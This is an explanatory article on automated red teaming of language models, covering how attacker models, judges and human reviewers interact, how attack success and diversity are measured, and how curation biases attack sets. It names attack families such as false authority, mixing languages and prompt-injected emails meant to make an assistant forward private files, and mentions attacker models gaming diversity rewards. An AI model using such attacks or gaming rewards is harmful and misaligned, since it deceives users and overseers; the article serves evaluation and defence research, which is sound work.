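# Human Curation as a Bottleneck and a Source of Bias in Automated Red Teaming

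## How do automated red teaming and human curation work together?

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it for simulated break-ins before AI developers did. In early red teaming of language models, mostly people typed the prompts and recorded what went wrong. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced automated red teaming, in which a language model writes the attacks. This method now accounts for much of the published work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collected 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

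Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up constantly in this literature. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difference matters for defense. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but an assistant facing a prompt injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task.

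In many automated red teaming pipelines, people still choose which machine-written attacks to run, keep in a test set or use for training. This is human curation, and the people who accept, edit or reject the attacks are reviewers. Curation can keep out worthless attacks, but it takes time and may favor attacks that look sensible to the reviewers.

### One cycle, step by step

An automated pipeline has three roles. The attacker model writes the attacks, the target model (or a larger system built on it) receives them, and the judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple classifier or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and the target's response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. One model can fill several roles. In *PersonaTeaming*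 (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a method that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, graded the responses and was one of the six targets.

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads its users' email. A full cycle, with human review included, would run like this:

1. The attacker model proposes. It receives instructions and a goal, such as getting the assistant to forward a private file, and writes a batch of candidate emails.
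2. A reviewer reads the candidates and accepts, edits or rejects each one.
3. The pipeline runs the surviving attacks by placing each email in a test inbox and asking the assistant to do an ordinary task.
4. The judge examines what the assistant did and records a success or a failure.
5. The team, or a rule that the team has written, keeps some of the results.
6. The kept attacks go back to work, as training data for the target, as a test for later models or as examples for the attacker model's next batch.

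AdaTest, a 2022 testing tool in which a language model suggests tests and a person picks the ones to build on, follows this pattern fairly closely. Many newer systems leave out the second step. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is an attacker model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. Its developers specify beforehand what it may control in each scenario (such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page) and what counts as a successful attack. They used its prompt injections to train GPT‑5.6. *AdversaBench* (2026) automates the fifth step too. If all its model judges agree that an attack worked, the pipeline saves it, and if they disagree, another model decides.

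Reusing successful attacks can steer the next round of red teaming. The training loop in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses each success in two ways. It rewards the attacker model, which makes similar attacks more likely in the next batch, and it adds a training example that teaches the target to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave. The rules for which attacks reach the scoring step and which count as successes therefore shape what the pipeline looks for next.

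### Where people make choices

The reviewer's choice is the most visible, but people make several others before it. For example, someone writes the attacker model's instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that these vary along thirteen dimensions, including their length, whether they contain examples and whether they define harm. They range from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that earlier papers rarely discuss these instructions.

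People also supply the starting examples and the categories of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Those who started from an existing dataset usually inherited its categories of harm along with its prompts, while those who started from scratch had to choose their own. One team testing for social stigmas asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

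People then decide which candidate attacks to run, which apparent successes to believe, and which results to put into a benchmark or training set. They can make that last choice long after the attacks were created. For example, one practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection of test cases, because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them.

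### Review before and after an attack runs

A reviewer who reads an attack before it runs has to predict from the text alone whether it will work, while one who reads it afterwards also has the target's response and can check whether it did.

Human review after a run is good at catching attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successes. *PISmith* (2026), a method for training an attacker model to write prompt injections, used a language model as its judge. To test it, two people labeled 200 results without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on every result and with the judge on all but four, which were partial or ambiguous successes that the judge had accepted. The sample included failed attacks as well as successful ones. A team that rechecks only the successes will never find the attacks that the judge wrongly marked as failures. Some decisions after a run are more about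 policy than fact. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues describe teams deciding, after a campaign, whether a surprising result breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one.

Mistakes made before the run are harder to detect. If a reviewer rejects an attack that would have worked, the pipeline never runs it and so never records the failure. Finding out how often this happens requires running some of the rejected attacks.

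Reviewers can also edit a model's suggestions, as well as accept or reject them. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), an early study of machine help for people writing questions that would fool a model, let the writers approve, modify or reject each suggestion. *MER-Bench* (2026), a collection of memes with machine-written annotations, comes from outside red teaming but shows how to track such decisions. It recorded whether annotators accepted each item unchanged, revised it lightly, rewrote it substantially or removed it, and 3,117 of 6,695 candidates survived. Any such record should list edits separately, because a reviewer may turn a strange attack into a familiar one. The original idea is then lost, but a bare acceptance rate would still count the item as a success for the attacker model.

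### Validity and plausibility

Reviewers can reject an attack because it lacks validity or because it lacks plausibility. An attack lacks validity if it does not test what it is meant to test, so that a "success" would not be a real failure of the target. It lacks plausibility if the reviewer does not think it looks realistic or likely to work.

Invalid attacks distort results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were not harmful. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts in the category for political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two. A model that answers such questions has not failed, even if the answers count towards the attack success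 rate. Mechanical filters are a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Tava counted an attack as valid if it had at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and did not open with a stock refusal, so a paragraph of nonsense would pass.

Judging whether an attack is plausible is a prediction, and it can be wrong. Deng and colleagues had 11 industry practitioners use their system through an interface, and all 11 were surprised by some of the prompts it generated from personas they had written. Even unrealistic suggestions gave them directions they would not have thought of, and one prompt that pleasantly surprised a participant went on to jailbreak the target. The study was too small and its sessions too short to show how often this happens, but it does show that an attack can look odd to an experienced person and still work.

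The distinction between an invalid attack and an implausible one is not always clear. If a test is meant to show what ordinary users will run into, an attack that no user would type is arguably both. Whether a user would type it doesn't matter if the test is meant to show how well a system withstands a determined attacker. Reviewers need to know the test's purpose before they can judge validity or plausibility.

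### Measuring a set of attacks

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attacks or test scenarios in which the target fails. The choice between them matters a great deal because a scenario can include many attempts. If a single attempt works 1% of the time and the attacker gets 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this arithmetic to criticize a published study that compared the best of 392 responses from one method with a single response from another. OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for its attacker model, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT‑5.1 and with 0.05% of its direct prompt injections against GPT‑5.6 Sol. These two figures can't be compared directly because they differ in target, type of injection, and what they count.

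The judge affects the score too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compared verdicts on the same 100 prompts and responses. The success rate was 66% according to GPT-4, 77% according to Llama Guard (a safety classifier) and 70% according to people.

Three further terms describe the variety of attacks, which success does not measure. Diversity is how much the attacks in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much an attack differs from those already known. For instance, *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares each new attack with a pool of earlier successful ones. Coverage is the share of the target's possible failures that the set reaches. Developers most want coverage, but they cannot measure it directly because nobody has a complete list of the possible failures. In practice, they count how many categories on some list the attacks have reached, so the result depends on the quality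 of the list.

Success and coverage can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a target has exactly five weaknesses, each open to a different attack family (a group of attacks that rely on the same idea). Two teams write five prompts each.

| Prompt | Set A | Result | Set B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False authority: a manager | Success | False authority | Success |
| 2 | False authority: an auditor | Success | Role play | Failure |
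| 3 | False authority: a technician | Success | Mixing languages | Success |
| 4 | False authority: a lawyer | Success | Spreading a request over several turns | Failure |
| 5 | False authority: a police officer | Failure | Claiming the task is already done | Failure |

Set A has an attack success rate of 80% and found one weakness in five prompts, while Set B has a success rate of 40% and found two. Review before the run can distort the comparison further. If a reviewer had removed Set B's three failed prompts beforehand, its success rate would have been 100%, but it would still have found only two weaknesses.

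Something similar happens with real attacker models. He and colleagues trained one target on attacks from *PISmith*, which had succeeded 68.75% of the time during red teaming, and another on attacks from a rival method, which had succeeded 33.39% of the time. Against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, the target trained on *PISmith*'s attacks failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other target. The researchers attribute the gap partly to mode collapse, in which an attacker model settles on a few kinds of attack and repeats them.

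Researchers usually check for this with one of two measures. Self-BLEU measures how many of each prompt's words, or short runs of words, also appear in the other prompts in the set. A high score means a repetitive set, so Deng and colleagues report diversity as 1 minus self-BLEU. But self-BLEU can miss repetition, because people can say one thing in many ways. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give an example in which someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. Five replies that all amount to "not much" can share hardly any words, and a word-based measure could not reliably tell such sets from sets of five different answers. Set A could likewise appear diverse by self-BLEU if the attacker model used different words in each prompt.

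The other measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two prompts is commonly 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Tava, for example, has the attacker model write eight attacks for the same harmful goal and averages the distance over every pair of valid ones. Embeddings can identify paraphrases, at least to a degree. But they reflect everything in a text, including its subject matter and any padding, and the trick that makes an attack work may be a small part of that. He and colleagues point out that an attacker model can earn a reward for distance by rephrasing sentences or inserting unrelated text while using the same strategy. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) likewise warns that spread among embeddings does not necessarily mean variety in attack style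 or risk category, and *RedTopic* (2025) proposes a separate measure of topic variety.

In ordinary text, Tevet and Berant found that embedding-based and similar neural measures detect differences in content better than word counts do, and that human raters do better than both. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) has since confirmed the advantage of content-based measures over word overlap. Human reviewers may therefore help preserve variety, but in pilot tests Tevet and Berant also noticed that people rated a varied set as less diverse when its writing was poor, and that they struggled to rate sets of more than ten items. Reviewers of machine-written attacks face long lists of often clumsy text, in which a worthless attack and an unfamiliar one can look much alike. The central question is therefore whether human review removes bad attacks, unusual attacks,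 or both.

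## Why do people review machine-written attacks, and how much does it slow the work?

Teams review machine-written attacks because many of the attacks are invalid and because automated judges often misjudge the results. An early and often repeated estimate was that around 90% of the attacks were invalid or ambiguous. It comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests how well language-understanding models withstand attacks.

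### Where the 90% figure comes from

The attacks in this benchmark are mostly small edits to ordinary sentences, such as a swapped synonym or a typo. They target classifiers, programs that sort text into categories (film reviews into positive and negative, for example). An attack succeeds if the classifier labeled the original sentence correctly but labels the edited one differently. It is valid only if a person would still give the original label, because an edit that turns a positive review into a negative one should change the label.

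Wang and colleagues generated attacks against three classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that predate chatbots, and filtered the attacks in four steps. The table shows results for the five methods that alter individual words, averaged over five tasks.

| Step | Who decides | Removed, per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The attack must also fool the other two classifiers | Automatic check | 54.6 |
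| The attack may alter at most 15% of the words | Automatic check | 25.9 |
| At least four of five annotators must agree on the answer | People | 7.7 |
| The answer they agree on must be the original one | People | 4.6 |
| Kept | | 7.2 |

The automatic checks removed about 80 of every 100 attacks before any annotator read them, but failing either check does not show that an attack is invalid. If an edit fools one classifier but not the other two, the first classifier has still failed. The limit on altered words is only a rough test of whether meaning is preserved, and some sentences keep their meaning through heavier editing. Annotators read the remaining 19 or 20 attacks and rejected about 12 of them as invalid or ambiguous. That is 63% of the attacks they read, well below 90%.

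Even the 63% applies only to the attacks that people reviewed. The first check may have raised the share of invalid attacks, because an edit can change all three classifiers' answers by changing the correct answer. The second probably lowered that share by removing the most mangled sentences. These numbers don't show how people would have judged the other 80.

The annotators' disagreement is stronger evidence that the attacks needed checking. Fleiss' kappa measures how much several people agree beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the qualified annotators, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.74 on ordinary sentences, depending on the task, but only between 0.11 and 0.38 on the attacks. It rose to between 0.44 and 0.67 after curation, though removing the sentences that people disagreed about was bound to raise it. A test set full of ambiguous sentences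 makes classifiers look weaker than they are, because some of their "mistakes" are answers that many people would give too.

### Attacks that look wrong but are valid

Wang and colleagues kept attacks with typos and bad grammar as long as annotators agreed on the answer, so their human filter tested validity but not plausibility. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured both. The researchers showed 378 people short reviews of films and services, some altered by nine word-replacement methods, and asked whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had changed it.

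The participants put 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the untouched ones in the wrong category, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error. They suspected computer alteration in 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the untouched ones.

How machine-made an attack looked was a poor guide to whether it was valid. People read 87% of the attacks from one method, Kuleshov, correctly but suspected 64% of them of being machine-made. For another method, BAE, they read only 55% correctly and suspected 51%. A reviewer who rejected everything that looked machine-made would therefore have discarded a larger share of Kuleshov's attacks than of BAE's, even though Kuleshov's were far more often valid. Altering more words also made people more suspicious without making the attacks any less valid.

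Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that how the text reads to a person matters for some attacks. A phishing email or fake news story has to get past an automated filter and then convince a human reader, so awkward wording can make it fail. Their argument holds for those cases but not for a jailbreak, where the attacker may be the only human reader.

Attacks written by people also need checking. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change words in film reviews until a classifier misclassified them, while keeping the original sentiment. Independent raters found that only 58% of the successful attempts kept the sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automated methods.

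These studies all involve older classifiers that choose from a few fixed answers, so their percentages do not carry over to current language models. An attack on a chatbot usually has no original answer to preserve. The closest equivalent to an invalid attack is a false success, in which the judge labels a response harmful although the target refused, wrote nonsense or gave a harmless answer.

### False successes and missed ones

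False successes can be very common among the results that a judge flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had marked as harmful. The responses came from four open models, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless, so 78% of the apparent successes were false. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but most of its human scores are at the harmless end, which fits the counts.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, were right only slightly more than half the time.

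These were unusually hard cases. The researchers spent their labeling budget only on responses that the first judge had flagged as successful, because most of the others were plain refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore does not measure how judges perform on all of a target's responses, and the study could not count the successes that the first judge had missed.

Repeated attempts raise the odds of a false success as well as a real one. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one response in a thousand, independently each time, is almost certain to report a success even if the target never fails. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

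Adding judges did not solve the problem, because for several kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people. *AdversaBench*'s rule of saving an attack when all its judges agree would not catch such errors.

Some judges are much better than others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six of them on the same human-labeled responses. One dataset had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The best judge, JADES, matched the human label 95% of the time, and the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark matched it 85.5% of the time. A judge can be good enough for estimating a success rate and still be a poor choice for deciding which attacks to keep. The JailbreakBench judge's other scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, including 30 that were not real successes, and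 missed 18 that were. It would have reported an attack success rate of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, because the two types of error partly cancel out. But more than a third of the attacks it passed on for a test set or for training would have been failures.

Other comparisons show a similar spread. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one judge matched human labels 82% of the time and another 69%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested its judge on deliberately difficult cases. The researchers agreed with the judge 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request.

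Judges can also miss real successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, used three automated scorers and counted a jailbreak only if all three criteria were met. To check the scorers, team members labeled 600 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT‑5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scorers wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and a third of the successful attacks in biology. Overall, they agreed with people on 89% of responses, though that figure may be slightly high because the team re-examined only the disagreements, which could raise the agreement but not lower it.

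Strict scoring is reasonable for a leaderboard, where a false accusation could do serious harm to a developer, but it is riskier for a team that wants to fix every failure it can find.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

Reviewers agree fairly well when they have a clear question to answer. Two annotators on the FAR.AI team each labeled a fifth of the sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Three annotators for *JailMeter* (2026) judged whether each of 100 responses fully answered a malicious question, and reached a kappa of 0.86.

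Reviewers can agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers read the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether a response legitimized the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm. Each of the remaining responses in the set of 859 was then labeled by one person. If that person's reasons guide what the attacker model tries next, a different reviewer might have led it to try different attacks.

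Human verdicts are also hardest to check on the cases that a pipeline would most naturally send to a person. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator read 341 responses on which an automated grader's five verdicts had split. The annotator agreed with the grader's overall label 56% of the time, which was no better than chance given how often each reported a success. The annotator later relabeled 124 responses and gave the same answer 93% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement. But this consistency does not show that the annotator was right and the grader wrong.

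High agreement among reviewers shows that they apply a rule the same way, but the team still has to defend the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly definition of unsafe behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Reviewers could apply that definition perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

### What a "human acceptance" score mixes together

A test set in Tibetan script shows how the wording of a rule can blur the difference between validity and plausibility. In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite the 90% figure as a reason for including human annotation. They first removed attacks in which the number of edits exceeded a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then compared each remaining attack with the original and rated its "human acceptance" from 1 to 5. The researchers kept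 only the attacks that all three rated 4 or 5.

The rating covers both appearance and meaning. Preserving the meaning is a question of validity, since a changed meaning may call for a different answer, while whether a reader notices the edit is closer to plausibility. Under the guidelines, an edit scores 1 if it significantly changes "the appearance or semantics" of the text, and 5 if a careful reader either sees no change in appearance or finds no change in meaning. An obvious misspelling that leaves the meaning intact could qualify for either score.

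A team that sees a low score, such as a 2, cannot tell whether the attack was broken or only looked odd, so it cannot recover the valid attacks that were scored low. Requiring all three annotators to accept an attack removes still more valid ones. If each annotator would independently accept a given valid attack 90% of the time, all three would accept it only 73% of the time.

Cao and colleagues wanted attacks that people would not notice, so it was reasonable for their benchmark to judge appearance. Two ratings would have served that purpose equally well and kept the reasons for rejection separate. Combining those reasons in one rating is a more serious problem if a team uses the scale for attacks that no human target will read.

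### How many hours review takes

Before automation, writing the attacks was the slow part. In a study by Mozes and colleagues, crowdworkers took an average of 111 minutes to rework four film reviews, though times varied widely, and only about half of the attempts fooled the classifier. Attacker models remove most of that work, but someone still has to read the attacks they generate. OpenAI describes human red teaming as a bottleneck, and one practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ran a competition that produced more than 2 million conversations, too many to hire people to read.

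Reading 2 million conversations once, at 30 seconds each, takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten full-time reviewers. The total depends heavily on the time per conversation and on how many people read each one.

| Time per conversation | One reviewer each | Three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2,800 hours | 8,300 hours |
| 30 seconds | 16,700 hours | 50,000 hours |
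| 60 seconds | 33,300 hours | 100,000 hours |

The lowest of these times matches the five seconds of careful observation or thought that Cao and colleagues asked for before an annotator gave a high score. The highest is close to the pace in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Participants there earned £3 per questionnaire, at an average of £9.89 an hour, which implies they took about 18 minutes to read 18 texts and answer several questions about most of them. Each text had at most 50 words. Reviewing a long conversation, or a log of everything an AI agent did on a computer, would take longer.

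Careful review also costs money and needs qualified people. Wang and colleagues gave 100 crowdworkers a qualifying test for each task, and between 33 and 70 passed. Those who passed judged attacks in batches of ten for double the training pay, which was $0.40 to $1.00 per batch. If the doubled rate was also per batch, the five judgments for each attack cost $0.40 to $1.00 in total. Annotators rejected most attacks, so each one that survived cost roughly $1.10 to $2.70. Specialists who can assess a response about chemistry or computer security charge far more.

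A team with 100 hours a week for review can read 12,000 attacks if each one takes a single reviewer 30 seconds. If the attacker model writes 12,000 attacks a week, the team can read all of them. If it writes 120,000, the team can read 10%, and if it writes 1.2 million, 1%. In general, the share a team can read is the review time available divided by the time needed to review every attack, up to 100%. The time needed is the number of attacks multiplied by the seconds per attack and the number of reviewers per attack. The effect on a pipeline also depends on where the review takes place.

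If people must approve every attack before it runs, the pipeline can never run more than 12,000 a week, and a faster attacker model only lengthens the queue. If people check results afterwards, the pipeline can run at full speed, but the share they check shrinks. The FAR.AI test took the second approach. Its first stage ran 1,500 attack variants with 40 harmful requests on four models, producing 240,000 responses. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would have taken 2,000 hours. To validate the scorers, people labeled 600 responses from preliminary runs, a number equal to 0.25% of the first stage's responses.

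### What reviewers see when they cannot see everything

A team with too much to read can hurry its reviewers. Cutting the time per attack from 30 seconds to 15 doubles the number they review, but it leaves less time for attacks that need thought, such as a conversation whose purpose becomes clear only after several turns. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worried that anonymous crowdworkers might rush to earn their pay.

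Fatigue probably matters too, though the studies above provide little direct evidence of its effects. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each participant only nine attacks, with two attention checks for those recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, and Wang and colleagues used batches of ten. By contrast, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each attack would read 960 in an eight-hour day, some of them distressing. Reviewers who have read hundreds of texts may well agree with each other less than people who have read ten.

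The alternative is to rank the attacks and read only the top of the list, which gives the ranking rule a great deal of influence. If there is time for 1% of the attacks, the rule in effect rejects the other 99%. Each rule also exposes a different type of error:

- Reading only the reported successes catches false ones but not missed ones.
- Reading the cases on which judges disagree directs effort to the ambiguous results. It skips errors that all the judges share.
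- Reading a random sample can estimate both types of error, but it rarely turns up an uncommon failure. If one unflagged response in a thousand is a real success, a random sample of 600 has only a 45% chance of containing even one.

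## How could a reviewer's sense of plausibility narrow the attacks?

When reviewers favor attacks that look plausible, they change the mix of attacks as well as the number. A simple model shows how. Suppose the attacker model proposes an attack x with probability p(x), and the reviewer accepts it with probability a(x). The attacks that survive follow a new distribution, q(x), which is proportional to p(x) × a(x):

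q(x) = p(x) × a(x) / ā

Here ā is the overall acceptance rate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attack's share of the kept set grows if its acceptance rate is above average and shrinks if it is below. A reviewer who accepts every kind of attack at the same rate makes the set smaller without changing the mix. The formula also works for whole attack families, with p as a family's share of the proposals and a as its acceptance rate.

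### A worked example

Suppose an attacker model writes 1,000 attacks in four families, and reviewers accept attacks from the common families more readily. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show how many attacks would succeed if the team ran all 1,000, and how many of those successful attacks the reviewers keep.

| Family | Proposed | Accepted | Kept | Success rate | Successes in all | Successes kept |
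|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 700 | 50% | 350 | 2% | 14 | 7.0 |
| False authority | 200 | 40% | 80 | 3% | 6 | 2.4 |
| Mixing languages | 80 | 10% | 8 | 15% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Claiming the task is already done | 20 | 5% | 1 | 20% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 43.9% | 439 | 3.6% | 36 | 10.8 |

All four families survive, so a simple count would show no loss of variety. The effective number of families also depends on their shares. It is the exponential of Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each family's share. Four equally common families give 4, a single family gives 1, and an uneven mix falls between. In this example, review lowers the effective number from 2.34 to 1.78.

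The effective number always falls if each family has a lower acceptance rate than the next most common one. Review can also raise it. If the four acceptance rates were in reverse order, reviewers would keep only 97 attacks, but the effective number would rise to 3.6.

Losing variety matters here because attacks from the rare families succeed most often. They make up a tenth of the proposals but 16 of the 36 successes. Review keeps about 11 successes, while a random sample of 439 attacks would contain about 16 and require no reviewer time. In general, review keeps more successes than a random sample of the same size only if reviewers accept a larger share of the attacks that would succeed than of those that would fail. In this example, they accept 30% of the attacks that would succeed and 44% of those that would fail.

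This calculation assumes that reviewers can't tell good attacks from bad ones within a family, such as role-play. If they could identify the successful attacks in each family perfectly, they could keep 29 of the 36 at the same acceptance rates. Whether review helps therefore depends on how well reviewers judge attacks within a family, as well as on their preference for familiar families.

### When rejecting unusual attacks is right

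The example so far counts every success as real. Suppose instead that 15 of the 16 successes in the two rare families are false. Perhaps the judge mistakes harmless answers in mixed languages for harmful ones, or the target agrees that a task is done but has done nothing wrong. Review would then keep about 9.5 real successes and 1.3 false ones, compared with 9.2 real and 6.6 false in the random sample. Review would now do better than random sampling instead of worse, though it would keep only slightly more real successes.

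The random sample contains more real successes unless about 89% of the unusual apparent successes are false. If three-quarters are false, the random sample still has 10.5 real successes to the reviewers' 9.8, but a third of its apparent successes are false, compared with a tenth of those that reviewers keep. That trade might be acceptable to a team that rechecks every success, but probably not to one that trains a model on the results without checking them.

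Unusual successes are probably invalid more often. An attacker model rewarded for success may exploit anything the test lets it change. OpenAI therefore lists validity beside diversity among the goals for its attacker model, and notes that a real attacker might control part of a web page but not how the target's search tool works. An attack that tampered with the search tool could look highly original but reveal nothing about real risks. Unusual text is also often bad writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, cites earlier work on raising a model's sampling temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Higher temperature was only weakly related to how novel the writing seemed and more strongly related to incoherence.

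In the extreme case, every decision the reviewers make is correct. A perfect reviewer would produce the acceptance rates in the table if half of the role-play attacks were invalid, along with 60% of the false-authority attacks, 90% of those that mix languages and 95% of those that claim the task is done. The effective number would still fall to 1.78, but the pipeline would lose nothing of value, because review would not change the mix of valid attacks. An overall rejection rate of 56% isn't suspicious in itself, since the annotators for Adversarial GLUE rejected 63% of the attacks they read because they found them invalid or ambiguous.

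Acceptance rates and diversity scores are the same whether reviewers are discarding good attacks or bad ones. To tell which is happening, someone has to find out what the rejected attacks would have done.

### The selective labels problem

If the team never runs the rejected attacks, nobody learns whether they would have worked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). In their example, a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge has released that person on bail, so the data cover only the defendants whom judges chose to release.

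D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a small-loans company that wanted to automate its decisions. The company could use repayment records to check whether the software was right to refuse loans that a loan officer had approved, but it had no such records for loans that the software would have approved and the officer had refused. A red team that wants to replace its reviewers with an automated filter has the same difficulty, because it can check the filter's extra rejections against past results but not its extra acceptances.

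Without further assumptions, such data give only a range for the number of successes that reviewers missed. In the worked example, reviewers rejected 561 attacks, so the results are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 561 missed successes. The true number is 25, because 4.5% of the rejected attacks would have succeeded. Assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the kept attacks, at about 2.5%, gives an estimate of 14.

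The team could in principle avoid that error by estimating a separate success rate for each family, but it would have only eight attacks that mix languages and one that claims the task is done. There is a 22% chance that all nine fail. The team might then reasonably conclude that neither family works, and its later reviewers would have data to justify rejecting attacks from both families.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard statistical adjustments for a biased sample often fail when decision-makers determine which outcomes are observed, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If reviewers reject every attack in some family, that family has no results to extrapolate from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains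 exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance and that unrecorded information did not influence the decision. The second assumption seems doubtful when a reviewer rejects an attack because it "feels wrong".

Randomization gets around part of the problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that if a coin flip decides which of two human-run procedures handles each case, the data are enough to calculate exactly how much better one procedure is than the other. A red team could randomly send attacks to strict or lenient reviewers and learn which group lets through more real successes. It would still not know how many real successes both groups reject. But a red team can also run the rejected attacks, an option that lenders and courts mostly lack. Approving a bad loan loses money and releasing a dangerous defendant can get people killed,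 while running a rejected attack in a sealed test environment usually carries little risk or expense.

### Do evaluators favor the familiar?

The worked example assumes that reviewers prefer familiar kinds of attack. Research on how people rate chatbot responses and scientific work gives some reason to expect this, though the bias may be weaker than in the example.

Some of the evidence comes from the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for typicality bias, a preference for conventional text over equally good but less conventional text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They measured how typical each response was by the average log-probability per word fragment that a base model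 (one trained only to predict text) assigned to it. For each standard deviation by which one response was more typical than the other, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high.

However, two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The conventional one may be clearer, in which case raters were right to prefer it. Zhang and colleagues also tested four other datasets, where the preferred response was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, but they could not match those pairs on correctness. GPT-4 labeled one of those datasets, so replacing human reviewers with a model would not necessarily remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites evidence that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

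An effect of this size would narrow the attacks only moderately. Suppose that reviewers accept half of the role-play attacks, and that the odds of acceptance fall by a factor of 1.45 with each rarer family. The acceptance rates would be 50%, 41%, 32% and 25%, and the effective number of families would fall from 2.34 to 2.07, compared with 1.78 in the original example. Reviewers would keep about 14 successes, compared with 17 in a random sample of the same size. The acceptance rates in the original example require a much stronger bias than Zhang and colleagues measured.

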